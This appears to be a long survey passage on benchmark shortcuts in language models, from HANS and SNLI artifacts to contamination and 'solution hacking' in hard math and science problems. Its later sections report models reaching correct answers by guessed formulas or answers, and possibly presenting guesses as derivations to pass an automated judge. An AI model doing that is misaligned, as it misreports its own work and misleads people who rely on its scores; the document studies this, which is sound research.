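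A low partial-input score can mislead too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. For instance, A with B meant entailment and A with F meant contradiction. A model that saw only one sentence could do no better than guess, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either.

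They found a milder version in SNLI itself. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When they added just the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items that had counted as hard. One of these items had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the added noun "camera". The noun gives a person no reason to choose contradiction, but captions that mention a camera often describe someone smiling at it. So the hard set still contained cues that could inflate a model's score.

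### Predicting the shortcut in advance

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in inference tests, points out that a partial-input baseline also doesn't reveal which cues a model uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) instead guessed three rules that a model might have learned and built a test in which each rule would fail. The test, HANS, shares its name with von Osten's horse and stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems.

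All three rules concern how the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise:

| Rule: a premise implies... | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT's accuracy when the hypothesis follows | BERT's accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
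| Constituent: any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

The training data favored these rules. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that supported the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right 89% of the time it applied. About half of the contradicting pairs had a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

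HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence patterns. In half of them the hypothesis follows from the premise, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. Its six HANS scores average about 55%, close to chance, because it was nearly always right on pairs where the shortcut rules gave the right answer and nearly always wrong on the rest. Three other models with different designs showed the same pattern, mostly scoring below 10% on the pairs where the rules fail.

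BERT did have some grammatical skill. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", which a model following the lexical overlap rule would always get wrong. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, it scored 0%. Later copies of BERT varied widely on these pairs, so the 0% score may be partly due to chance.

HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI, and McCoy and colleagues checked whether this could explain the results. They excluded more than half of their online workers for failing simple control questions, and the rest averaged 76% on HANS. Workers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MultiNLI. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97% on HANS. The online workers made about as many mistakes when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75% right) as when it didn't (77% right). BERT made almost all its errors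 when the hypothesis didn't follow, so the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain them.

### A weak model or missing examples?

BERT might fail on HANS because it cannot learn the grammar involved, or because its training data contained too few examples that required it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a way to tell these explanations apart. The experimenter trains the model a little further on examples from the challenge set, then retests it on both that set and the original test. If the model now passes the challenge and keeps its original score, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails, the model itself probably has a weakness. If its score on the original test falls, the two datasets may conflict, for instance because they contain different artifacts.

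McCoy and colleagues had similarly added 30,000 new pairs built on HANS's patterns to the MultiNLI training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained BERT. It scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose only slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could evidently learn these distinctions, but the original training set hadn't required it to.

But BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the 30 patterns, so McCoy and colleagues trained it again with some patterns left out and tested it on those. With the subject-object swap left out, BERT still got all such pairs right, so it had learned something general about word order. With valid passives left out, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on them was 0%, down from 100% before any HANS-like training. The training data still contained invalid passives,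 and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them, rejecting every hypothesis that followed a passive premise.

The training also helped on another research group's test, which used comparisons such as one animal being nastier than another. BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the hypothesis didn't follow rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Missing examples therefore largely explain why BERT failed, which matters to anyone who wants to build a better model. But this explanation does little to justify the original score. The same BERT that scored 84% on MultiNLI accepted "The doctor paid the actor" when the actor had paid the doctor, and a user could not have known this from the score.

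### Judging arguments without reading them

BERT had a surprising early result on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item in this test gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The possible warrants are that other search engines do not redirect to Google and that they all do. The system must pick the first, because the second would support the opposite claim.

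Choosing correctly seems to require knowing that Google is a search engine and understanding what makes a monopoly harmful. Guessing gives a score of 50%, and all but one of the systems in an earlier competition had scored 60% or less. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), BERT scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. This was the best of 20 runs. The median was 71.2%, and in five runs BERT failed to learn the task.

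Niven and Kao noticed that BERT found items easy when certain words, especially "not", appeared in one warrant and not in the other. They defined three measures for such a cue:

- Applicability is the number of items in which the cue appears in exactly one of the two warrants.
- Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the right one.
- Coverage is applicability divided by the total number of items.

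Across the whole dataset, "not" had 64% coverage and 61% productivity. A system that picked the warrant with "not" where it could and guessed elsewhere would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test items, where coverage was 77% but productivity only 52%, it would score just under 52%. So "not" by itself explains little of BERT's result. Niven and Kao found that other common words and word pairs were also cues, and that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, so it had probably learned to combine several cues.

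Niven and Kao then gave BERT partial inputs. BERT scored up to 71% when given only the two warrants, with no argument to match them to. Adding the reason raised its best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They add these gains to 71% to get 77%, and conclude that cues explain BERT's entire score. The sum is not conclusive, because it combines the best runs of separately trained models, and gains from different parts of an item don't necessarily add up.

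Their final experiment is more convincing. They made a second version of every item with the opposite claim, so that the other warrant became the right answer. For example, "Google is a harmful monopoly" needs the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google. The test included both versions, so each pair of warrants appeared twice with opposite answers, and no cue in the warrants alone could help, whether it was "not" or a word nobody had noticed. BERT trained on the original items scored at most 53% on this test, with a median of about 50%. A model that chose the same warrant for both versions of every item would score exactly 50%, however well it had done on the original items.

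Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This fits the trained models they tested, but BERT scored above chance when they also trained it on reversed items. They attribute that result to cues in the combination of claim and warrant. Their main experiment had disrupted those cues by giving the training and test items different patterns. As with HANS, a model's performance after more varied training does not show what its original score meant.

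### Small edits that change the answer

Niven and Kao could reverse every item because of how the task was designed, but most tests aren't designed that way. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for tests in general. Experts, usually the dataset's creators, make small edits to test items that typically change the right answer. For example, a sentence may correctly say that two similar dogs face each other in a photograph. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes it false. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so a model that relies on a cue there will repeat its old answer and be wrong.

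The edited items around one original form a contrast set. Formally, it is a sample of inputs x′ closer than some limit ε to the original x, together with their right answers. No agreed way to measure this distance exists for language, so the experts judged it themselves. Besides ordinary accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and all the edits right. If an edit changes the right answer, a model that ignores the edit scores zero for that set.

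They made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them for language inference, and tested a leading model on each. These are four of the results:

| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a viewpoint support a claim or oppose it? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
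| DROP: questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic (F1) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |

The edits might have made the items harder, so members of the team tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that others had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, much less than the models' scores did. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a passage refers to, the team members lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so added difficulty probably explains part of the model's drop.

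DROP had no human comparison, and some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps. The model scored 67.5% F1 on those edits but only 47.3% on edits that changed the order of events. In the original data, questions about which event came first usually followed the order of the paragraph, so a model could have used that order instead of the dates. The edits to event order would have exposed this shortcut.

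The method is fairly quick. Most edits took one to three minutes, and at that rate 1,000 items would take about 17 to 50 hours. But as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, contrast sets can only reveal failures. The experts cannot write every possible edit, so a model that passes may still depend on a cue they left in place.

### Testing one word at a time

Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by how strongly they were associated with a label. A plain ranking like this puts rare words at the top, because a word that occurs once appears with only one label, so researchers had to choose cutoffs by hand. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) replaced those cutoffs with a statistical test. They assume that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should make any answer more likely, because meaning depends on how words combine. They call tasks that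 meet this condition competency problems.

SNLI has three labels in roughly equal numbers, so a word should go with each label a third of the time. Let n be the number of times the word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ the expected share of 1/3. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The denominator is the standard error for a word with no bias. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing them all at the usual thresholds would produce hundreds of false alarms. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold, a z of about 5, for counting a word as an artifact.

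In a made-up example, one word occurs 18 times, 12 of them in contradictions, so p̂ is 0.667. The standard error is 0.111 and z is 3, which is too low to rule out luck. Another word occurs 20,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions. Its standard error is 0.0033, so z is 8 and the word counts as an artifact, although its share of contradictions is less than three percentage points above chance. A ranking by p̂ would put the rare word far above the common one.

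The test found many more artifacts in the real data than earlier rankings had suggested, including ordinary words. "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

Gardner and colleagues also calculate how strong a cue a given bias creates. Suppose a task has two labels, and people who write or select examples reject a fraction r of those in which a certain word goes with the second label. The fraction of the word's remaining examples that have the first label is then 1/(2 − r). If they reject half, it is 1/(2 − 0.5), or two thirds, however many examples they collect. The standard error shrinks as n grows, so even a slight bias will eventually produce a large z.

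A high z shows that a cue exists, but not whether a model uses it, a question Srikanth and Rudinger later raised about partial-input baselines. Gardner and colleagues partly answered it by giving a model trained on SNLI one word at a time as its entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability after the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. This shows that the model had learned these cues, though it might treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

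The assumption behind the test is open to dispute. "Amazing" appears more often in positive film reviews, and a program that sorts reviews should use that. Gardner and colleagues accept this for a practical system, but argue that a test of understanding must remove the correlation, because a competent reader would not judge a review by one word. Whether using a correlation counts as cheating depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

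Their analysis also points to a risk in training models on contrast sets. In theory, edits remove word cues best when they change the right answer about half the time. BoolQ edits typically changed the answer 43% of the time, and the edited questions had few artifacts left. Every IMDb edit changed the answer, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. When edits always reverse the answer, the words they leave unchanged can become cues for the opposite answer.

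### Later models on HANS

BERT still fails HANS after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports overall accuracy of about 52%, averaged over three runs, and between 1% and 10% on the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. Of the training methods it compares that kept accuracy high on the other pairs, the best raised BERT's overall score to 65%.

Stronger models improved without training on any HANS-like examples. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), a later model, DeBERTa-v3-base, scored about 98% on the lexical overlap part of HANS. T5-11B, a model with 11 billion weights, scored about 99% after training on SNLI. A model that followed the overlap rule would get about half of that part right. DeBERTa learned the task from the same MultiNLI examples as BERT, so a lack of HANS-like examples cannot be the whole reason for BERT's failure. The models'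 earlier training on general text, or their design, must have made a difference.

Models kept relying on the other two rules, subsequence and constituent, for longer. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) tested OpenAI's models under two conditions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 94% to 100% of the pairs where the hypothesis follows. On pairs where it doesn't follow, GPT-4 scored 92% to 94% for lexical overlap, but only 46% to 48% for subsequence and 35% to 49% for constituent. It could usually tell who had paid whom, but when a sentence began "If the artist slept", it often accepted that the artist slept.

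Low scores on HANS don't always come from these rules. Under one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16% or less on both kinds of pair. A model that relied on the rules would have done well whenever the hypothesis followed, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have had trouble with the answer format instead. High scores can also mislead, because the HANS pairs have been public since 2019 and later models may have seen them in training. That could have helped GPT-4 with lexical overlap, but it would not explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on the rest of the same public test.

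## Do current models still earn points through shortcuts?

Researchers built SNLI and HANS for models first trained on the task. Developers now publish scores on broader and harder tests, in subjects such as law, graduate science and competition mathematics. A model can still gain points by using cues in the items, remembering the items, or finding the answer with a method that skips the reasoning. Showing that these opportunities exist is easy, but measuring how many points the strongest models gain from them is much harder.

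### Words that predict the answer

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues looked for cues in 19 benchmarks on topics from moral judgement to legal reasoning. For each, they trained a simple classifier on surface features of the questions, mainly words and word pairs, much as Gururangan and colleagues had done for SNLI. This classifier cannot reason about law or morality, so if it predicts the right answers better than chance, the questions must contain cues.

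The benchmarks have between two and seven possible answers, so raw percentages would not be comparable. Pacchiardi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here Pₒ is the share of answers the classifier predicted correctly, and Pₑ is the share it would get right by guessing. On a test with two equally common answers, 60% correct gives a κ of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6. The best classifier had a κ above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. The value was above 0.6 on two of them, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial relations.

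To see whether language models used these cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the scores of 44 models on items the classifier got right and items it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items it got right. The evidence for these four companies was moderate (adjusted p-values between 0.05 and 0.1), and for the other seven it was weaker or absent. The items the classifier got right might also simply be easier, and the researchers call their evidence inconclusive.

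A search for cues can also miss them. CLadder, which generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, had seemed to be among the least predictable of the 19 benchmarks. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of simple classifier, a random forest, on surface features of CLadder questions, and it got 87% right. Many of the questions give the probability of an outcome without and with a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question includes up to seven probabilities.

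Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. A formal solution needs a description of which variables influence which, but five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers removed it. The researchers also removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a similar test from another group, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

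The models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions online, according to Clarke and colleagues. The program can always generate new questions, but they follow the same patterns, so a model can benefit from having seen earlier questions even if it hasn't seen the new ones. Four open models that had probably never seen CLadder data scored between 52% and 64% on it. After training on 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80%.

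But nobody outside the companies knows what the leading models saw in training. The CounterBench results also complicate the explanation. The random forest scored 79.1% there, so leading models that scored near 50% cannot have been relying on the same combination of features. A model might also make up for the deleted description by assuming the simplest causal structure, a shortcut it could use without having seen CLadder.

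### Answering without the question

In a multiple-choice test, the options can contain cues too. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran a partial-input test by prompting four open models of the time, including Llama 2, with only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, which asks how a described situation continues, and where Llama 2 scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag's right answers come from people and its wrong ones from a language model, so differences in style may give them away.

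Exact memory of the test did not explain these scores. Balepur and colleagues made all four options identical or left them blank, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. The models hardly ever beat the baseline. They usually did worse when they judged the options one at a time, so they had probably been comparing the options, as someone might pick the only even number out of four.

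Models could sometimes work out the missing question from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues asked Llama 2 to guess science questions from their options and then answer the questions it had guessed. In 43 cases, it chose the right option and its invented question had an answer among the options. Of those questions, 42% meant the same as the original. A model that reconstructs a question is doing some real reasoning, so a high score from the options alone isn't always due to a superficial cue.

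Training on the options reveals how much information they contain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without the question, and tested it on new items from the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
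| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, and its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong ones. The extra options make guessing less likely to succeed, but they apparently also make the right answer easier to spot. TruthfulQA's makers cut the options per question from four to two because the right answer was often the odd one out, but the revised version still contains enough cues for a score of 83%.

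As with SNLI's artifacts, a model that sees the whole question doesn't necessarily rely on these cues. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% when given MMLU-Pro's answer options without the questions.

Chandak and colleagues therefore also tested models without options. In what they call answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with the reference answer. They kept only questions specific enough to have a single answer without options. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored 60%. Some open models with good multiple-choice results dropped in the rankings, while several of OpenAI's chat models rose.

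Guessing explains part of the fall, because a model that can solve 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest would score 70%. The options also let a model check its work. Chandak and colleagues observed that models often worked out an answer without using the options, found that it matched none of them, and tried again. This takes some skill, but a model doesn't get the same feedback when a user asks an open question.

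### Remembered questions

To measure how much a model gains from memory, researchers need new questions that are as hard as the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, without using language models. The new set, GSM1k, matches GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

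GSM1k's creators also checked whether its problems matched GSM8K's by testing people who had not written them. Shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, these people identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems were no harder.

The largest drops on the new set were about 8 points. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so its GSM8K score was inflated but mostly reflected an ability to solve such problems.

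Strong models may do well on new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones, or their developers may filter the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap between its scores on old and new problems, and the company is unlikely to have protected just one model from contamination. The result may not carry over to harder tests, where memorization could add more points because models can solve fewer of the problems without it.

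*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) is more recent and reaches a more alarming conclusion, but its methods are weaker. Reddy and Karmakar tested six models on MMLU, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which were no longer the newest. They first searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained both the answer and a good part of the wording. The rate was highest in philosophy, at 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

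Reddy and Karmakar estimate that this contamination adds about 4 points to the average score. They calculated the gain rather than measuring it, multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04). The calculation assumes that exposure raises scores, so it cannot be evidence of that effect.

GPT-4o then reworded 100 other questions. When the new wording described key names indirectly, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Memorisation could cause such a fall, but so could harder wording, and the experiment had no human comparison to rule that out. However, GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on plain paraphrases than on the originals, the opposite of what memorisation would predict. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how its answers were read. The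 average for the original wording is 61.5% across models but 66.0% across subjects, although both figures should summarise the same answers.

In their last experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid a word of the question or the text of a wrong option and asked the model to restore it. Based on the answers, they counted an average of 72.5% of the questions per model as memorised. They put the chance of guessing a hidden word at almost zero, but anyone can complete "the speed of ... in a vacuum" without having seen the sentence. A fair comparison would measure how often the models restore hidden text in questions written after their training. The study gives good reason to think contamination of MMLU is possible, but its figures are little help in estimating how many points contamination adds to a model's score.

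### Right answers by the wrong method

Even when a question is new and contains no cues, a model may be able to find the answer without the intended reasoning. Ren, Zhai and colleagues call this solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026). They count a solution as a hack if it reaches the correct final answer but uses a shortcut at an essential step in place of the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. They don't count a valid method that differs from the reference solution, or a guess at a minor intermediate value.

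They describe five strategies:

- Numerical search means homing in on a value by repeated calculation when the problem calls for an analytical derivation.
- Enumeration means trying candidates, often stopping at the first one that fits.
- Pattern guessing means turning a few observed cases into a general rule without proof.
- Formula guessing means recalling or inventing a formula and then fitting or checking it.
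- Answer guessing means proposing a plausible answer and checking only that it fits the given facts.

Another category holds the remaining cases, such as dropping a condition and solving the easier problem that results.

In one physics problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the forces, wrote that it remembered the answer as a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The answer was correct, so it would have earned full marks on an ordinary benchmark.

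Two chemistry solutions show how small the difference between a clean solution and a hacked one can be. In both, a model had to identify a metal salt and did so by testing candidates. In the clean solution, the model first used the given masses to derive an equation that any candidate had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. In the hacked one, the model began with thallium sulfate from memory and checked that it contains 81% metal by mass. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Such a solution can be a hack even if every step is correct, so a program that only looks for mistaken steps will often miss it.

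Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and another 603 to textbook problems. A panel of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, judged the solutions by majority vote. The researchers refined the panel's instructions using solutions that experts with PhDs had labelled as hacked or clean.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. These rates include flagged solutions with wrong answers. The rates for the two harder sets also include older and weaker models. With only the strongest current version from each family, those rates were 16.1% and 26.3%, so the rate still rises with difficulty.

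A flag on a wrong answer doesn't inflate a score, so the more relevant figure is the share of correct answers that the panel flagged. It ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. Ren and colleagues subtract these answers to get what they call derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all problems with a correct answer and no flag:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − flagged share of correct answers).

GPT-5.5, for example, answered 48.1% of the problems correctly. The panel flagged 21.0% of those correct answers, so the model's adjusted accuracy is 38.0% (0.481 × 0.79).

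| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the eleven models but only the third-highest adjusted accuracy. The order of the top three is uncertain, however, partly because the voting rule differed for the three models on the judging panel. To prevent bias, no model judged its own solutions, so both of the other judges had to agree to flag one. Solutions from models outside the panel needed only two votes out of three. This difference may have contributed to Gemini's low rate of flagged solutions, 8.2%.

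### How reliable is the judge?

The adjusted scores depend entirely on the panel's judgement. The panel missed 40 of the 103 solutions that experts judged to be hacked (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 they judged clean (17%). Because it missed more than it wrongly flagged, Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds.

This doesn't follow for every model. Suppose the true share of hacked solutions is t. With these error rates, the panel would flag

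0.61t + 0.17(1 − t),

which is less than t only if t is above about 30%. In the experts' sample t was 35%, and the panel flagged 32%, slightly too few. If t were 10%, it would flag about 21%, more than twice the true share. The panel flagged less than 30% of all solutions for seven of the eleven models. For the strongest versions on Humanity's Last Exam, a flagged rate of 26.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 21%.

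The error rates probably vary, though. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, so it could not have wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones there. Ren and colleagues also deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the experts' sample, which may have made false alarms more common there than among ordinary solutions. When they checked an earlier judge, a single model, they corrected for that selection and still found that it flagged too few solutions. For the three strongest models in the sample, the estimated rate of hacking in physics rose from 13% to 22%. So the panel may undercount even where hacking is fairly rare, but nobody has shown that it always does.

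The judge's reliability also varies by subject. In mathematics it agreed with the experts on 79.6% of the solutions, whereas a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 54%. In chemistry it agreed on 64.9%, slightly less than the 67% such a judge would have reached, so the chemistry rates are weak evidence. Only one expert labelled each solution, so it is unclear how often two experts would have agreed.

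### What happens when shortcuts are forbidden?

Ren and colleagues also gave hard problems to the three models that formed the panel, told them not to take shortcuts, and let them decline any problem they could not solve rigorously. In the strictest version, a model had to name its method before solving and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. A milder version allowed systematic search where that was the intended method.

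| Result | Ordinary prompt | Milder instruction | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Solutions flagged | 22.3% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 34.7% | 35.1% | 31.3% |
| Problems declined | 0% | 13.1% | 22.5% |

When the models had to derive the answers that they had reached by shortcuts, their adjusted accuracy did not rise, and they declined to answer many more problems. Adjusted accuracy should have risen if they had been able to derive those answers. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score had never reflected the intended reasoning.

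The strictest instruction lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, but 3.4 of those points came from solutions that the panel had counted as properly derived. For Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy fell by 16.2 points and adjusted accuracy by 8.2, so about half of the loss came from properly derived solutions. The milder instruction gives a better idea of what the models could derive, and it lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

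Another version of the instruction raised adjusted accuracy on olympiad-level mathematics from 51.9% to 56.2%. A model may therefore take a shortcut even when it could have derived the answer, so a flagged shortcut doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.

A fall in flagged solutions could also come partly from models making guesses read like derivations, because the instruction tells them what the judge will look for. The earlier judge had accepted a solution in which a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although the number equals 23² × 1867. An expert caught the error by doing the arithmetic.

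### Is search a shortcut or a skill?

The main example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is a problem that asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 to see which were prime. It then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended derivation, and its check showed only that the six primes had the right product.

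Here, however, the fit is conclusive, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. Taking the root to narrow the search is also sensible mathematics. Ren and colleagues accept candidate testing when it is a recognised method and the check is conclusive, so the example arguably meets their standard.

Another of their cases is much harder to defend. A model had to find the longest closed route through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it to 1,038. The solution didn't show that the formula still held for so many points.

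Most of the flagged solutions resemble the circle problem more than the primes. In mathematics, the panel attributed 44% of them to formula guessing, 25% to answer guessing and 9% to numerical search. Numerical search was even rarer in physics and chemistry. These shares are approximate because the earlier judge often disagreed with experts about which strategy a model had used. Still, accepting every numerical search as legitimate would change the overall results only slightly.

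Whether search should earn credit depends on what the score is supposed to show. An engineer who can test each design may not care how a model found it. A scientist with an open question has no reference answer to check against, so the derivation may be the only reason to believe the result. Only 7% of GPT-4.1's flagged solutions were correct, so someone who relied on them without checking would usually have been misled. But flagged solutions from Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max were correct more often than clean ones, so a missing derivation doesn't necessarily mean that a strong model's answer is wrong.

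Newer models also seem to take fewer shortcuts. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions on 289 hard problems, with one outside model as the judge for each family:

| Family | Solutions flagged, from the oldest version to the newest |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

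The rate fell in six of the seven steps. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which was also less accurate than the version before it. Different judges scored different model families, so rates can be compared within a row of the table but not between rows. Ren and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct final answers encourage solution hacking and that later training has reduced some of it, but they did not test either idea.

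### The car wash

A model can also get the right answer by habit, and that habit can fail on an unusual question. In February 2026, a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model could score full marks on a benchmark of such questions by always recommending the car, without noticing the unstated constraints the questions seem to test. To detect this habit, they ask a second question in which the constraint no longer applies, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that had noticed the constraint would now say "walk".

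Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of this kind, and each pair differs by a small edit. In one, a heavy couch becomes a lamp. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version and the right answer changed between them. Let A be how often a model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies, and R how often it does so when the constraint is absent. Its paired accuracy is then

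½(A + 1 − R).

A model that always chooses the cautious option has an A of 100% and an R of 100%. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, but its paired accuracy would be 50%.

| | Cautious when the constraint applies (A) | Cautious when it doesn't (R) | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
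| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

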